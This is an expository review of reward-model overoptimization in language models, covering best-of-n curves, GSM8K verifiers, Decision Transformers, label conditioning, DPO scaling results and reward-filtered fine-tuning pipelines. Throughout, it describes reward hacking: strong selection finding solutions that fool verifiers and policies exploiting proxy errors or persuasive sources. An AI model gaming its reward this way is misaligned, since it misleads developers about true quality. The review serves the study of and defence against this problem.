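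The 56% matters for quality-label conditioning because that method is meant to beat the average of its training data. If preferences add up like chess ratings, as they do in the reward model, the 68% and the 56% together imply that people would have preferred an unselected answer to a demonstrator's only about 37% of the time. Selection turned an imitator that was worse than the demonstrators into one that was somewhat better. Human preference showed no decline up to n = 64, which corresponds to a label given to the top 3% or 4% of outputs.

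OpenAI's researchers estimated the curve between and beyond a few human measurements by averaging best-of-n results over every set of n answers in a pool of N. Gao and colleagues later used the same estimator for their curves. Each set is a fair best-of-n trial, so the estimate is unbiased even though the sets overlap.

Take four answers to a maths problem. Ranked by proxy reward from worst to best, they are wrong, wrong, right and wrong.

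- A single draw is right one time in four, or 25%.
- There are six possible pairs. The right answer wins the two in which it meets a lower-ranked answer, for 33%.
- There are four possible triples, and the right answer wins only the one that leaves out the top-ranked answer, for 25%.
- The one set of four returns the top-ranked answer, which is wrong, for 0%.

So a pool of four samples is enough to show both a rise and a fall. A single problem is weak evidence, and the published curves average over hundreds or thousands of problems.

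The top-ranked answer in a pool of N carries a weight of n/N, so when n equals N, the estimate for each problem depends on a single answer. A pool several times larger than n gives steadier results. The points on the curve also come from the same data, and measuring the drop from the highest point of a noisy curve to its end tends to exaggerate the drop.

The estimator needs a verdict on all N answers, which is a lot of work for human judges. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained a second reward model on separate comparisons to supply the verdicts. They checked its predictions against real human preferences and found them good up to n = 64. They expected the second model to overestimate quality at larger n, since strong enough selection would exploit its errors too.

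#### Luck in the search results

Some of WebGPT's gain probably would not carry over to a conditional model. Each run of WebGPT includes a browsing session, and *WebGPT* suggests that best-of-64 did well partly because it could visit many more websites and judge in hindsight which visits had been useful. Browsing explained almost as much of the variation in reward-model score as answering did. Some of the variation in browsing comes from the model's choice of searches, which conditioning can improve, and the rest comes from what the web happens to return. A model prompted for a top-rated answer gets one session and can't control what the web returns, so its gain should fall short of best-of-64's. This difference disappears for text written without tools.

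The paper also has an example of a fault that selection does not remove. OpenAI's researchers collected 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?", and 20 of them mentioned America. The answer with the highest reward-model score, which best-of-64 would have returned, explained that there is no typical American wedding, although the question did not mention America. The researchers worried about a more serious version of this problem. Labellers judged factual accuracy from the references supplied, which rewards a model for picking sources that labellers find convincing, even if they are not a fair sample of the evidence. On a human preference curve, success at this would appear as higher quality.

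### Verifiers for school mathematics

A maths problem with a known answer can be marked without relying on a judge's opinion. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 for each of the 7,500 training problems, and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those marks. At test time they sampled n new solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier scored highest.

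With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until n = 400 and then fell. Best-of-100 already gave most of the benefit, and with it the small model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. A peak at n = 400 corresponds to a threshold at about the top 0.5% by mean cut, or the top 0.7% by equal KL.

This decline is striking because the proxy was trained on checked answers instead of opinions, and on solutions from the same base policy that it later ranked. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds adversarial solutions that fool the verifier. In the Goodhart taxonomy these would be extremal cases, since the model writing the solutions was not trained to fool the verifier. The verifier was trained on 100 solutions per problem, so the top-ranked solution from a search over 1,000 is of a rarer kind than most of those it was trained on.

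The amount of training data also mattered. With few training problems, picking the best of 100 solutions was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Cobbe and colleagues think the verifier memorized correct answers before it learned to recognize correct reasoning.

They also found that large pools keep helping if the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200, or 0.9%. Threshold conditioning can do nearly the same thing by drawing 30 answers from a model conditioned on the top 1% and taking the most common one. This should correct some of the verifier's mistakes as long as the wrong answers it scores highly don't all agree.

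Checked answers are still an incomplete measure of quality, because some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning, and both the training labels and the test count them as correct. If the verifier gives such solutions high scores, stronger selection could make the reasoning worse while accuracy keeps rising. Cobbe and colleagues also estimate that errors or ambiguities spoil just under 2% of the problems.

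### Recent falls in accuracy

Several later experiments have found the same rise and fall with general reward models, which developers train on preferences over many kinds of text. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and ranked them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The top-ranked answer's average proxy reward rises with n by construction, but its accuracy rose and then fell on all three benchmarks.

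| Benchmark | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 | At n = 512, score minus penalty | At n = 512, penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Accuracy peaked before n = 512, then fell by much more than the reported uncertainty. On the last benchmark, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell by nine tenths from its peak, to 1.7%. That is so low that the reward model was presumably selecting a recognizable type of bad response, such as one without a usable final answer. With two Skywork reward models of comparable size, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell.

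The right-hand columns test whether the fall comes from selecting unusual answers. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to GSM8K's training questions. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those, so they used its error as a penalty for unusual answers. Subtracting this penalty from the reward model's score removed most of the fall on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard, which favors the extremal reading of overoptimization.

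But these numbers have another possible explanation. Selecting by the penalty alone, without the score, did better than the reward model's best result on every benchmark. Typical answers may be right more often, as in majority voting, in which case the penalty would help regardless of what was wrong with the scores. The comparison also suggests that this reward model is a weak judge of reasoning, so its curves are better evidence about weak proxies than about good ones.

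*RoBoN* (2025) found that best-of-n with single models lost significant accuracy at larger n on two more mathematics tests, MATH500 and MinervaMath. The paper tested n up to 256 and says reward hacking is the likely cause. Choosing adaptively among four different models reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it, and raised accuracy by up to 3.4% over the alternatives at n = 64 and 256. The four models were almost equally accurate on their own, so the advantage doesn't come from adding a stronger one.

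*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same problem in models that turn images and instructions into physical actions. As n grew, best-of-n increasingly selected candidates with inflated scores. That alone is ordinary regressional Goodhart and is compatible with steady improvement. A test of the softer, partly random rule that Khalaf and colleagues tried on summaries provides better evidence. The unsteered model completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and good settings of the softer rule added 8 to 9 points. A very soft setting lost most of that gain, while very sharp selection favored candidates with inflated scores.

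### Experiments without a decline

Gui and colleagues give the main evidence on the other side. They drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 and GSM8K, and scored the same answers with four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, as they normally would, none of the eight curves had a statistically supported downturn. The standard for finding a downturn was strict, because the confidence interval for the drop accounted for choosing the peak after seeing the data.

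The reward models then scored each answer without the question. With a reward model from the Tulu family, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6.0 percentage points at n = 256. The quality-by-percentile curve gives the prediction for conditioning. With the question included, the top 1% of answers by proxy reward were right 5.4 percentage points more often than the average answer, but without it they were right 3.1 points less often. A model trained on the scores given without the question, and faithfully conditioned on the top 1%, would therefore be less accurate than its base policy.

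When Gui and colleagues put a placeholder where the question should be, the peak moved to n = 96 and the drop shrank to 0.8 points, within the noise, so missing information was not the cause. The reward model could apparently score answers without the question, but not when the input had an unfamiliar format. Developers who label a large dataset with software can easily make a similar formatting mistake, and average scores might not reveal it.

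Gui and colleagues also analysed public pools of 32 answers per question, with 65 combinations of task and reward model. Failures among the top-ranked answers were rare, and all were in code generation. This may be because code can look excellent and still fail because of a single wrong character, though their data don't establish the reason.

Studies that test only one value of n mostly report gains. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, from the same series as the small reward models with which Yu and colleagues saw overoptimization. Best-of-64 raised accuracy from 84.0% to 92.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 44.1% to 52.5% on the harder MMLU-Pro. It also cut refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 0.4%. Testing one value of n can't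 rule out a higher peak at n = 16, but if there was one, most of the gain remained at n = 64.

These studies most likely disagree because their reward models differed in quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025) supports this explanation for small n. It found that a reward model's average score on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the average performance of best-of-16 on other tasks, though the correlation was weaker for trivia questions and for following formatting instructions. But the studies also differed in their base models, values of n and statistical standards, and no one has varied these one at a time.

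Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. The curves without a decline don't refute this claim, since accuracy could still fall beyond n = 256. But a decline at n = 10,000 would not matter to a developer who will never sample that many answers.

### Where the peaks fall

The table collects the results for which the range of n is clear. Percentages in the fourth column use the mean-cut rule.

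| Study and gold reward | Largest n | Peak n | Threshold at the peak | Fall by the largest n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebGPT*, human preference | 64 | No decline seen | – | – |
| Cobbe and colleagues, GSM8K | 3,200 | 400 | Top 0.5% | Plotted, not stated |
| Yu and colleagues, GSM8K | 512 | Below 512 | – | 7.7 points |
| Gui and colleagues, normal input | 256 | No supported decline | – | – |
| Gui and colleagues, Tulu model without the question, MATH-500 | 256 | 4 | Top 40% | 6.0 points |

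These results are as scattered as those with synthetic gold, where some small proxies did harm from the first extra draw and others showed no decline. The verifier's peak at n = 400 would fit Gao and colleagues' formula with α/β at about 4.5. The formula would then predict a loss of only about 4% of the gain by n = 3,200. This comparison is rough because the formula describes reward-model scores, not accuracy, but it shows how a real decline could easily go unnoticed on a test of 1,000 problems.

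Gao and colleagues also went up to n = 60,000, whereas most tests with people or answer keys stop at a few hundred. According to OpenAI's 2022 post on Goodhart's law, reinforcement learning in settings such as summarization typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n reaches that divergence only at about n = 60,000, so a curve that is flat or rising up to n = 256 is consistent with a peak at much larger n.

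For labels, the difference between the peaks is large. With a proxy like the GSM8K verifier, a label that one answer in 100 earns still falls before the peak. With the Tulu model and the malformed input, a label that one answer in five earns is already past it. A developer with checkable questions can test for the second situation with a simple check that Gui and colleagues ran on the public pools. The developer scores 32 answers to each question and sees whether the top four are right less often than the rest. If they are, the developer can choose a smaller n on half of the data and confirm on the other half that it helps. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where such a cap would help about as well as this check did, so a developer who has measured only ranking accuracy still has some evidence about whether to cap n.

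## Experiments that condition a model on a high label directly

In their footnote, Gao and colleagues suggested the most direct test of label conditioning, which is to request each proxy score from a Decision Transformer and plot the gold reward it achieves, as in their plots of gold reward against proxy reward.

Such a test would measure the requested score, the achieved proxy reward and the achieved gold reward at every setting. Comparing the requested score with the proxy reward shows whether the model delivers the label, while comparing proxy reward with gold reward shows whether outputs that earn a higher label are actually better. Both comparisons are needed because a model that misses the requested score can hide the loss of gold reward that Goodhart's law predicts. In the invented curve from the translation arithmetic, gold reward is E − 0.1E², which peaks at E = 5. Exact conditioning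 on E = 8, about the top 1 in 3,000, gives a gold reward of 1.6. A less accurate model that responds to the same request with outputs spread evenly between E = 4 and E = 8 averages 2.27. Someone who looked only at that gold reward would conclude that the extreme request was fairly safe, even though most of the outputs fell short of it.

The sampling would take fairly little compute. Generating ten answers per prompt for 1,000 prompts at each of twenty requested scores would produce 200,000 outputs, less than 2% of what Coste and colleagues generated for their best-of-n curves. The main extra work would be training the conditional model.

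Two published experiments each cover part of this design. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) compared the scores they requested with the scores the model achieved in games and simulated robot tasks, where the score is also the goal. In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) conditioned language models on a top label and had people rate the replies, but only for one label setting.

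### How a Decision Transformer works

A Decision Transformer learns from recordings of an agent acting in an environment, such as a video game. Each step of a recording contains the state of the game, the agent's action and the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come. In an episode that ends with 10 points, the return-to-go is 10 at the start and 7 once the agent has scored 3.

Chen and colleagues train a GPT-style network on these sequences to predict each recorded action from the return-to-go, the current state and a window of earlier steps. The network learns what players tended to do when 10 points were still to come and what they tended to do when only 2 were, and nothing in the training objective favors high scores.

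To use the model, a developer chooses a target return and supplies the starting state. The model picks an action, the environment responds with a new state and a reward, and software subtracts the reward from the target before the next step. This is the same method as prompting with "five stars", except that the label falls as the model receives reward.

For text, a score is usually given only once the answer is complete, so the label is the same at every word. This doesn't seem to hurt performance much. Chen and colleagues tested a version of their robot tasks that withheld all reward until the final step. On three datasets for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the model's score went from 107.6 to 107.3, from 82.7 to 78.5 and from 67.6 to 60.7, on a scale where an expert gets 100.

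### Requested and achieved scores

Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task for which they varied the target. The match was almost perfect in Pong and for two of the simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In some Atari games, such as Seaquest, they could also request a higher return than any in the training data, which they took as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

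Seaquest is an easy test of extrapolation, though. The model's normalized score there was 2.5, where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer. A player this weak may have many simple improvements left, and whatever makes its fair games better than its bad ones may keep helping for a while. Such gains are less likely when a model is asked to beat the best answer that any skilled writer gave.

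More importantly, Chen and colleagues' plots test whether the model delivers the return its label specifies. They can't test whether the label tracks true quality, because the return is the game's own score. Proxy and gold reward are therefore the same number, and overoptimization can't occur. If anything, a model that follows its label faithfully is more exposed to Goodhart's law, because it follows even extreme labels fully. A perfect diagonal on these plots would show that the model had learned to follow its label, but it wouldn't show whether star ratings track quality.

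The same experiments show how gold reward can fall under stricter selection for a reason unrelated to Goodhart's law. For comparison, Chen and colleagues tried threshold conditioning by filtering the data. They trained ordinary imitators on only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the recorded steps, ranked by the return of the episode each step came from.

| Task | All data | Top 40% | Top 25% | Top 10% | Decision Transformer |
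|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed-skill data | 27.6 | 31.0 | 58.6 | 70.6 | 82.7 |
| Walker, mixed-skill data | 36.9 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
| Pong | 85.2 | 72.7 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 106.1 |
| Breakout | 138.9 | 108.2 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 267.5 |

A stricter threshold helps on the robot tasks, as it should when the label is the true score, but it greatly reduces performance in the Atari games. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data, since the Atari set had 500,000 steps and keeping the top 10% leaves 50,000. The robot sets had only 25,000 to 400,000 steps, so the shortage must be relative to the difficulty of the task, and playing from images is harder to learn. The Decision Transformer avoids this drop because it trains on all the games and uses the label to tell good ones from bad.

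In the test in Gao and colleagues' footnote, gold reward could fall at the highest labels because those labels measure quality poorly, or because the model has seen too few examples with them to imitate. The achieved proxy reward distinguishes the two causes. If it keeps rising while gold reward falls, the problem is the label. If both fall, the model probably hasn't learned what the label means.

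### Luck in the record

A high score in the data may reflect good luck instead of good decisions, and a model conditioned on the score will then imitate people who were lucky. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between three actions, each making up a third of the training data. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The second is a coin-flip gamble that gives 1 half the time and loses an average of 6 otherwise, for an overall average of −2.5. The third is another gamble that never gives exactly 1.

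Suppose there are 600 recorded episodes, and a developer asks for a return of 1. The 200 safe episodes all paid 1. So did 100 of the 200 coin flips. Among the 300 episodes with the requested label, then, a third are gambles, and a faithful model gambles a third of the time. Its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

although it asked for 1 and could have had 1 every time. More data won't help, because the model's estimate of the conditional distribution is already correct. The trouble is that the label describes how the episode turned out, and the model controls only the action.

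Best-of-n behaves quite differently here if it chooses among finished episodes, because chance has already determined their returns. At least half of all recorded episodes have a return of 1 or more, so best-of-10 selects one of them at least 99.9% of the time. A best-of-n curve measured on finished episodes would predict a return of at least about 1 for conditioning, but the actual return is −0.17. WebGPT's luck with search results was probably a milder case of this.

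Paster and colleagues prove exactly when a model reliably achieves a requested outcome. They consider an outcome that occurs in the data and a model that copies the data's actions exactly, given the full history and the requested outcome. The model achieves the outcome every time if and only if knowing the outcome gives no additional information about how the environment responds at any step. An episode's probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses, and conditioning the model changes only the choices. The model therefore reproduces the recorded successes only if the environment's responses in those episodes were typical.

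A single written answer meets the condition automatically, provided that the text determines the label. Choosing a word always leads to the same next state, the text so far plus that word, so luck plays no part. Paster and colleagues list conversation, however, among the tasks with real randomness. If customers rate whole support chats, some top-rated chats contain a risky reply to a customer who happened to be patient. A model conditioned on five stars will give the same risky reply to impatient customers.

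The paper also reports tests of trained models. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly, except that it failed to block the rightmost column 20% of the time when it should have. Half of the training games came from a nearly optimal player, and half from a gambler who only stacked pieces on the right. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The paper gives two conflicting results for the return-conditioned model, 0.8 in its main table and at most 0.2 in the text.

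A rough calculation suggests that 0.8 is the more likely figure. If the careful player always wins and the gambler wins one game in five, the gambler supplies one recorded win in six. Exact conditioning on winning would then win 87% of games, for an average of 0.73. Plain imitation of the data would win 60%, for an average of 0.2, so the lower figure would mean that conditioning was no better than imitation. A simpler network without a transformer scored 0.24, which may be where the text's figure comes from. On either figure, conditioning on a win does worse than the near-certain win that was available.

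In a version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the return-conditioned model won about 57% of the time, whether it was trained on 5% of the data or all 5 million steps.

Their remedy changes the label. One network sorts episodes into groups by what the agent did, while a second tries to predict the environment's next response. Training penalizes the first network when its groups help the second predict, so that the groups don't reflect luck. Each episode's label is then the average return of its group. Conditioned on these labels, the model averaged 1.0 in the gamble and 0.99 in Connect Four, and won 81% of the 2048 games. For text, averaging several ratings of each answer serves the same purpose.

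### Quality labels on dialogue replies

Sodhi and colleagues applied the Decision Transformer idea to language models that suggest replies to customer-service agents. They trained small GPT-2 models on recorded conversations, generated replies with them and gave each reply one of two labels. A reply got the top label if its BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, was at least 0.6 against the human agent's reply. They then fine-tuned the models with the label as an extra token and conditioned on the top label at test time.

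In the table, "unlabelled" means a model fine-tuned on the same replies without labels, which is the right base policy for the comparison. All figures are for the smaller model, which has 82 million parameters and was fine-tuned on 80% of the generated data. The KL columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Dataset | Top label, unlabelled | Top label, on request | KL if the reply fixed the label | Largest KL consistent with the gain |
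|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD (retail) | 28.5% | 32.1% | 1.26 nats | 0.12 nats |
| MultiWoz (travel and restaurants) | 16.3% | 17.1% | 1.81 nats | 0.05 nats |
| TaskMaster-3 (cinema tickets) | 45.0% | 46.0% | 0.80 nats | 0.02 nats |

The requests barely moved the rate. By the usual arithmetic, a label held by 28.5% of outputs is worth about best-of-8 or best-of-9. The actual effect was weaker than best-of-2, which has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. (The last column uses Russo's result that faithful success conditioning raises the success rate by a fraction equal to the chi-squared divergence. KL divergence can't exceed the logarithm of one plus that fraction. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that the model learned the label faithfully and sampled its replies.)

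This is likely because the label depends on information the model doesn't have. Two sensible replies to the same customer can get different labels because the human agent happened to say one of them. The luck is now in the label rather than the environment, but the best-of-n arithmetic fails for the same reason it did in the gamble. If each reply had an independent 28.5% chance of matching, someone who already knew the human's answer could pick a match from four replies 74% of the time, but no model asked for a match in advance could come close to that rate.

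People rated the conditioned replies higher when they scored 100 examples from 1 to 3 on similarity to the human reply and relevance to the conversation. The original model averaged 1.98 for similarity and 2.62 for relevance, while the conditional model averaged 2.36 and 2.85, and both differences were statistically significant. Relevance is the more useful measure here because the label didn't measure it directly and a reply can be relevant without matching the human one. With this very mild selection, the label and human judgement improved together, as almost any theory of Goodhart's law would predict.

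The paper also reports a rise and fall in average similarity, but this result is a poor example of overoptimization in conditioning because the make-up of the training data changed too. Sodhi and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary model on only the replies above a similarity threshold. As they raised the threshold, average similarity rose, peaked and then dropped. At the strictest setting, only the human originals were left, so the model was back to its first round of training and performed about as well as it had then.

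There is one near-comparison with best-of-n. Sodhi and colleagues also used their models to rank replies written by the base model. On ABCD, the replies that the conditional model ranked highest earned the top label 25.7% of the time, compared with the 32.1% it achieved by writing replies itself. It would be wrong to conclude that conditioning beats best-of-n. If the ranking used the likelihood of each reply, as their description of the base model suggests, it rewarded replies for being common as well as for being good. Bayes' rule gives the correct score:

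P(top label | reply) ∝ P(reply | top label) / P(reply)

A developer can compute this ratio with one conditional model by scoring a reply with and without the label in the prompt. Ranking replies by the ratio would make best-of-n and conditioning use the same learned proxy, which a fair comparison requires.

Finally, they tried Quark, a 2022 method that repeatedly collects new outputs from the current model, labels them and retrains. On a fifth of the ABCD data, it matched the one-round model at first and was ahead by the fifth round. Repetition matters for Goodhart's law because it can select more strongly than a coarse label allows in one round. If the top label always means the best fifth of the latest outputs, and the model reproduces that fifth exactly each time, three rounds select the top 0.8% of the original distribution. The KL divergence is then 4.8 nats, about the same as best-of-340.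 Several rounds of conditioning on a common label can therefore push the model past the point where true quality peaks, even if one round would not.

### Training straight from preferences

Another family of methods skips the reward model and trains a policy directly on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The best-known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It starts from the formula for tilting and solves for the reward:

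r(y) = β × log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + a constant

Training then adjusts the policy until this implicit reward is higher for the preferred answer in each pair. Overoptimization may still be possible even though there is no separate proxy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven settings of β for each, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. As KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Runs with loose limits on divergence tended to perform best after training on only a quarter of the data, then get worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

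Rafailov and colleagues fitted their curves with Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, using GPT-4's win rate in place of gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. They add that a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fits about as well as the formula, and this is the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n. So the data don't show which law is better, but both describe a policy that no one optimized against a separate reward model.

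This decline may not fully carry over to conditioning, because part of it seems to come from a weakness in the preference objective itself. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The data contain one comparison in which A beats B, one in which B beats A, and none involving C. The objective depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy that splits its output evenly between A and B satisfies it perfectly, and so does one that gives A and B a probability of 0.001 each and C the remaining 0.998. In a small simulated task, all three methods did shift substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

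Training on labelled outputs doesn't have this gap. A model that learns to predict A and B under the label "good" has a log loss of 0.69 nats per answer if it splits its probability evenly between them, and 6.9 nats if it puts nearly all of it on C. Best-of-n can't drift towards C either, unless the base policy already produces it. So these curves are good evidence that Goodhart's law still applies without the reward model, but weaker evidence about where a conditional model would peak.

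Two of their side findings probably carry over better to label conditioning. The first is that weaker models relied more on length, the simplest feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones, and a penalty for length changed the curve without removing the decline. A small model trained on star ratings could similarly learn to associate five stars with long answers. The second is that how accurately a policy's implicit reward ranked the pairs had almost no relation to the policy's win rate. In best-of-n, ranking accuracy helps somewhat to predict where to cap n, but a developer who trains a model on labels shouldn't count on its training statistics for the same warning.

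### Checking the translation's assumptions

The translation from best-of-n assumed that both methods use the same labeller. When that labeller is a reward model, its mistakes are in the training data, and conditioning selects them just as best-of-n does. Chen and colleagues conjecture that conditional models need no special caution because they never optimize against a learned estimate of value that they could exploit. This is plausible for game scores but doesn't apply to labels from a reward model. Chen and colleagues also warn that someone with bad intentions could design the rewards to produce unintended behaviour. Neither they nor Sodhi and colleagues ran best-of-n and conditioning with the same reward model, so only the arithmetic supports this part of the translation.

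Training can change the base policy, and it is easy to credit the label for the result. On MultiWoz, the original dialogue model earned the top label 13.0% of the time and the conditional model 17.1%. Fine-tuning on the same replies without labels already reached 16.3%, so the label contributed only about a fifth of the gain. On ABCD, the rates were 27.6% for the original model, 28.5% after fine-tuning without labels and 32.1% with them, so the label contributed about four fifths. Comparing a conditional model with a best-of-n curve therefore requires the model fine-tuned without labels as a control, with the best-of-n samples drawn from it.

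*Equal selection on every prompt* fails badly in some robot experiments by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*. Each task had two phases, such as opening a drawer and then grasping the object inside. Some recordings showed only the opening, for a return of 0. Others began with the drawer already open and showed the grasp, usually for a return of 1. The top label was therefore common in the data but never appeared in a recording that started where the test did. A Decision Transformer never completed any of the three tasks, while a plain imitator with a different architecture completed 7%, 38% and 61% of its attempts. Similarly, if only billing questions earned five stars in a text dataset, a model asked for a five-star answer to a legal question would have no example to learn from.

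Faithful learning depends on the number of top-labelled examples, and one of Chen and colleagues' tasks lets us measure this. An agent must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random actions succeed 3.1% of the time, so conditioning on success should select at about 3.5 nats. The Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time when trained on 1,000 random episodes, about 31 of them successful, and 94.6% of the time when trained on 10,000, about 310 of them successful. Best-of-n with a perfect checker would need n = 40 to match the first result and n = 93 to match the second. Both results are impressive for imitation of random behaviour, and they show that adding data can more than double the selection strength, measured in n, that a developer gets from a fixed label.

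The remaining assumption was that the requested label occurs in the data. Results on Seaquest suggest that violating it can be harmless, but Zhou and colleagues prove that a Decision Transformer can fail even in a fully predictable environment where the data cover every action in every state. In their construction, the data contain two routes that start with different actions and earn the same mediocre return. Pieces of these routes can be combined into a better one, and a developer asks the model for that route's return, which does not appear in the data. Zhou and colleagues assume that the model then falls back on a mixture of the behaviours it has seen, so it picks its first action at random and sometimes picks the wrong one. The theorem depends on this fallback assumption, and a real network might respond differently.

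Their maze experiment suggests that the assumption is often about right. Half of the recorded runs took a long detour to the goal, and half took the start of the short route but stopped partway. Their average return was 40.7 and the best was 71.8. The Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, roughly midway between the two. It didn't combine the two kinds of run into the short route, and it didn't match the best recorded run. Drawing a few recorded runs and keeping the best would probably have done better.

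Zhou and colleagues' own method reached 91.5 by adding examples with the missing label to the data. It learns a simulator from the recordings, generates new runs in it, keeps only those whose predicted return is higher than any on record, and trains a return-conditioned policy on them. In the robot tasks it raised the success rates to 48%, 51% and 68%. But the predicted return is a proxy, so keeping only the runs predicted to beat every real one selects strongly for the simulator's errors as well as for good routes. In a maze the simulator can be accurate enough that this doesn't matter. A developer who used a reward model to find "six-star" answers in the same way would be relying on it where it has the least data.

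## Evidence from training pipelines that filter by reward

Developers of several large language models already use rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a close relative of label conditioning. They discard the outputs that scored badly and train on the rest, whereas label conditioning tells the model which outputs scored well. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer chooses prompts and a trained reward model, has the current model write several answers to each prompt, ranks the answers with the reward model, and fine-tunes the starting model on the top ones. The book also reports that developers have published little about how they choose the prompts and the reward model, or how they order the stages.

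Fine-tuning on selected outputs moves the model towards their distribution. A perfectly trained model produces best-of-n output in a single draw if the developer kept the best of n answers to each prompt, or performs threshold conditioning if the developer kept every answer above a score threshold. Russo therefore treats Decision Transformers and filtering followed by fine-tuning as versions of one method. The training software in *OpenRLHF* (2024) supports both, and a developer could compare them on the same scored samples by training one model on only the selected samples and another on all of them, with the scores included in the input.

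The filtered model is intermediate between best-of-n and a label-conditioned model. Its training data are best-of-n winners, but at test time it has no scorer and produces only one sample, so it must have learned what made those winners score highest. It also has only one selection strength, which the developer fixed before training.

### How strongly developers select

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model, using only rejection-sampling fine-tuning until the fourth. In each round, the developers sampled answers from the latest 70-billion-parameter model and kept the one that their best current reward model scored highest. The paper discusses pools of 10 to 100 answers, which would be 1.4 to 3.6 nats per round. The smaller Llama 2 models were trained on answers selected from the large model, so their gains reflect both selection and learning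 from a better model.

Meta's researchers cited Goodhart's law as a reason to check their scorer. They compared it with a more general reward model trained on public data, saw no divergence, and suggested that regular updates might be preventing one. They also had two judges compare the chat models with ChatGPT. GPT-4 was less favourable than Meta's own reward model, although it still gave the latest version a win rate above 60%. Selection had probably raised the reward model's scores by more than it raised quality, as regressional Goodhart predicts, but quality had improved too. (That version had also been through reinforcement learning, so filtering can't take all the credit.)

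*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt. For each of six rounds, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far. A further filter kept examples that scored in the top quarter on the reward model or got full marks from a Llama model acting as grader. The two scorers often disagreed, and Meta combined them because this found the most good examples in an internal test. But accepting a high score from either one also lets in examples that only one scorer overrates. Coste and colleagues found that the opposite rule, using the lowest score, prevented overoptimization.

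Developers now often filter reasoning examples by checking their answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and kept only the correct ones. Rules checked some answers, and a language model compared others with a reference answer. After removing solutions with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, DeepSeek had about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds and fine-tuned its original base model on the whole set.

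The strength of a correctness filter depends on how often the model was already right. Keeping only correct solutions applies 0.1 nats of selection on a problem the model solves nine times in ten, and 2.3 nats on one it solves once in ten. Correctness is also much closer to true quality than a reward model's score is, so this filter leaves less room for Goodhart's law. The problem that remains is mostly solutions that reach the right answer by a bad method. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) kept only search sessions that ended in a correct answer, then used a second model to check them for shortcuts.

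*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a similar stage in training an embodied vision-language model. The developers drew four attempts per question, required a correct answer, and favoured questions on which the retained attempts agreed. If all four attempts are correct, the filter removes none of them, so a preference for agreement fills the dataset with questions on which selection among answers is weakest. This may be a sensible way to avoid lucky guesses, but it means the pipeline selects questions at least as much as answers.

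Two other recent pipelines rely on learned scores. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes a query-suggestion system trained on the three highest-scoring unique candidates out of 50 generated per context. Ignoring duplicates, this selection is about as strong as best-of-25. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) reports that 57.1% of 357,300 samples passed a fixed threshold on an automatic image score.

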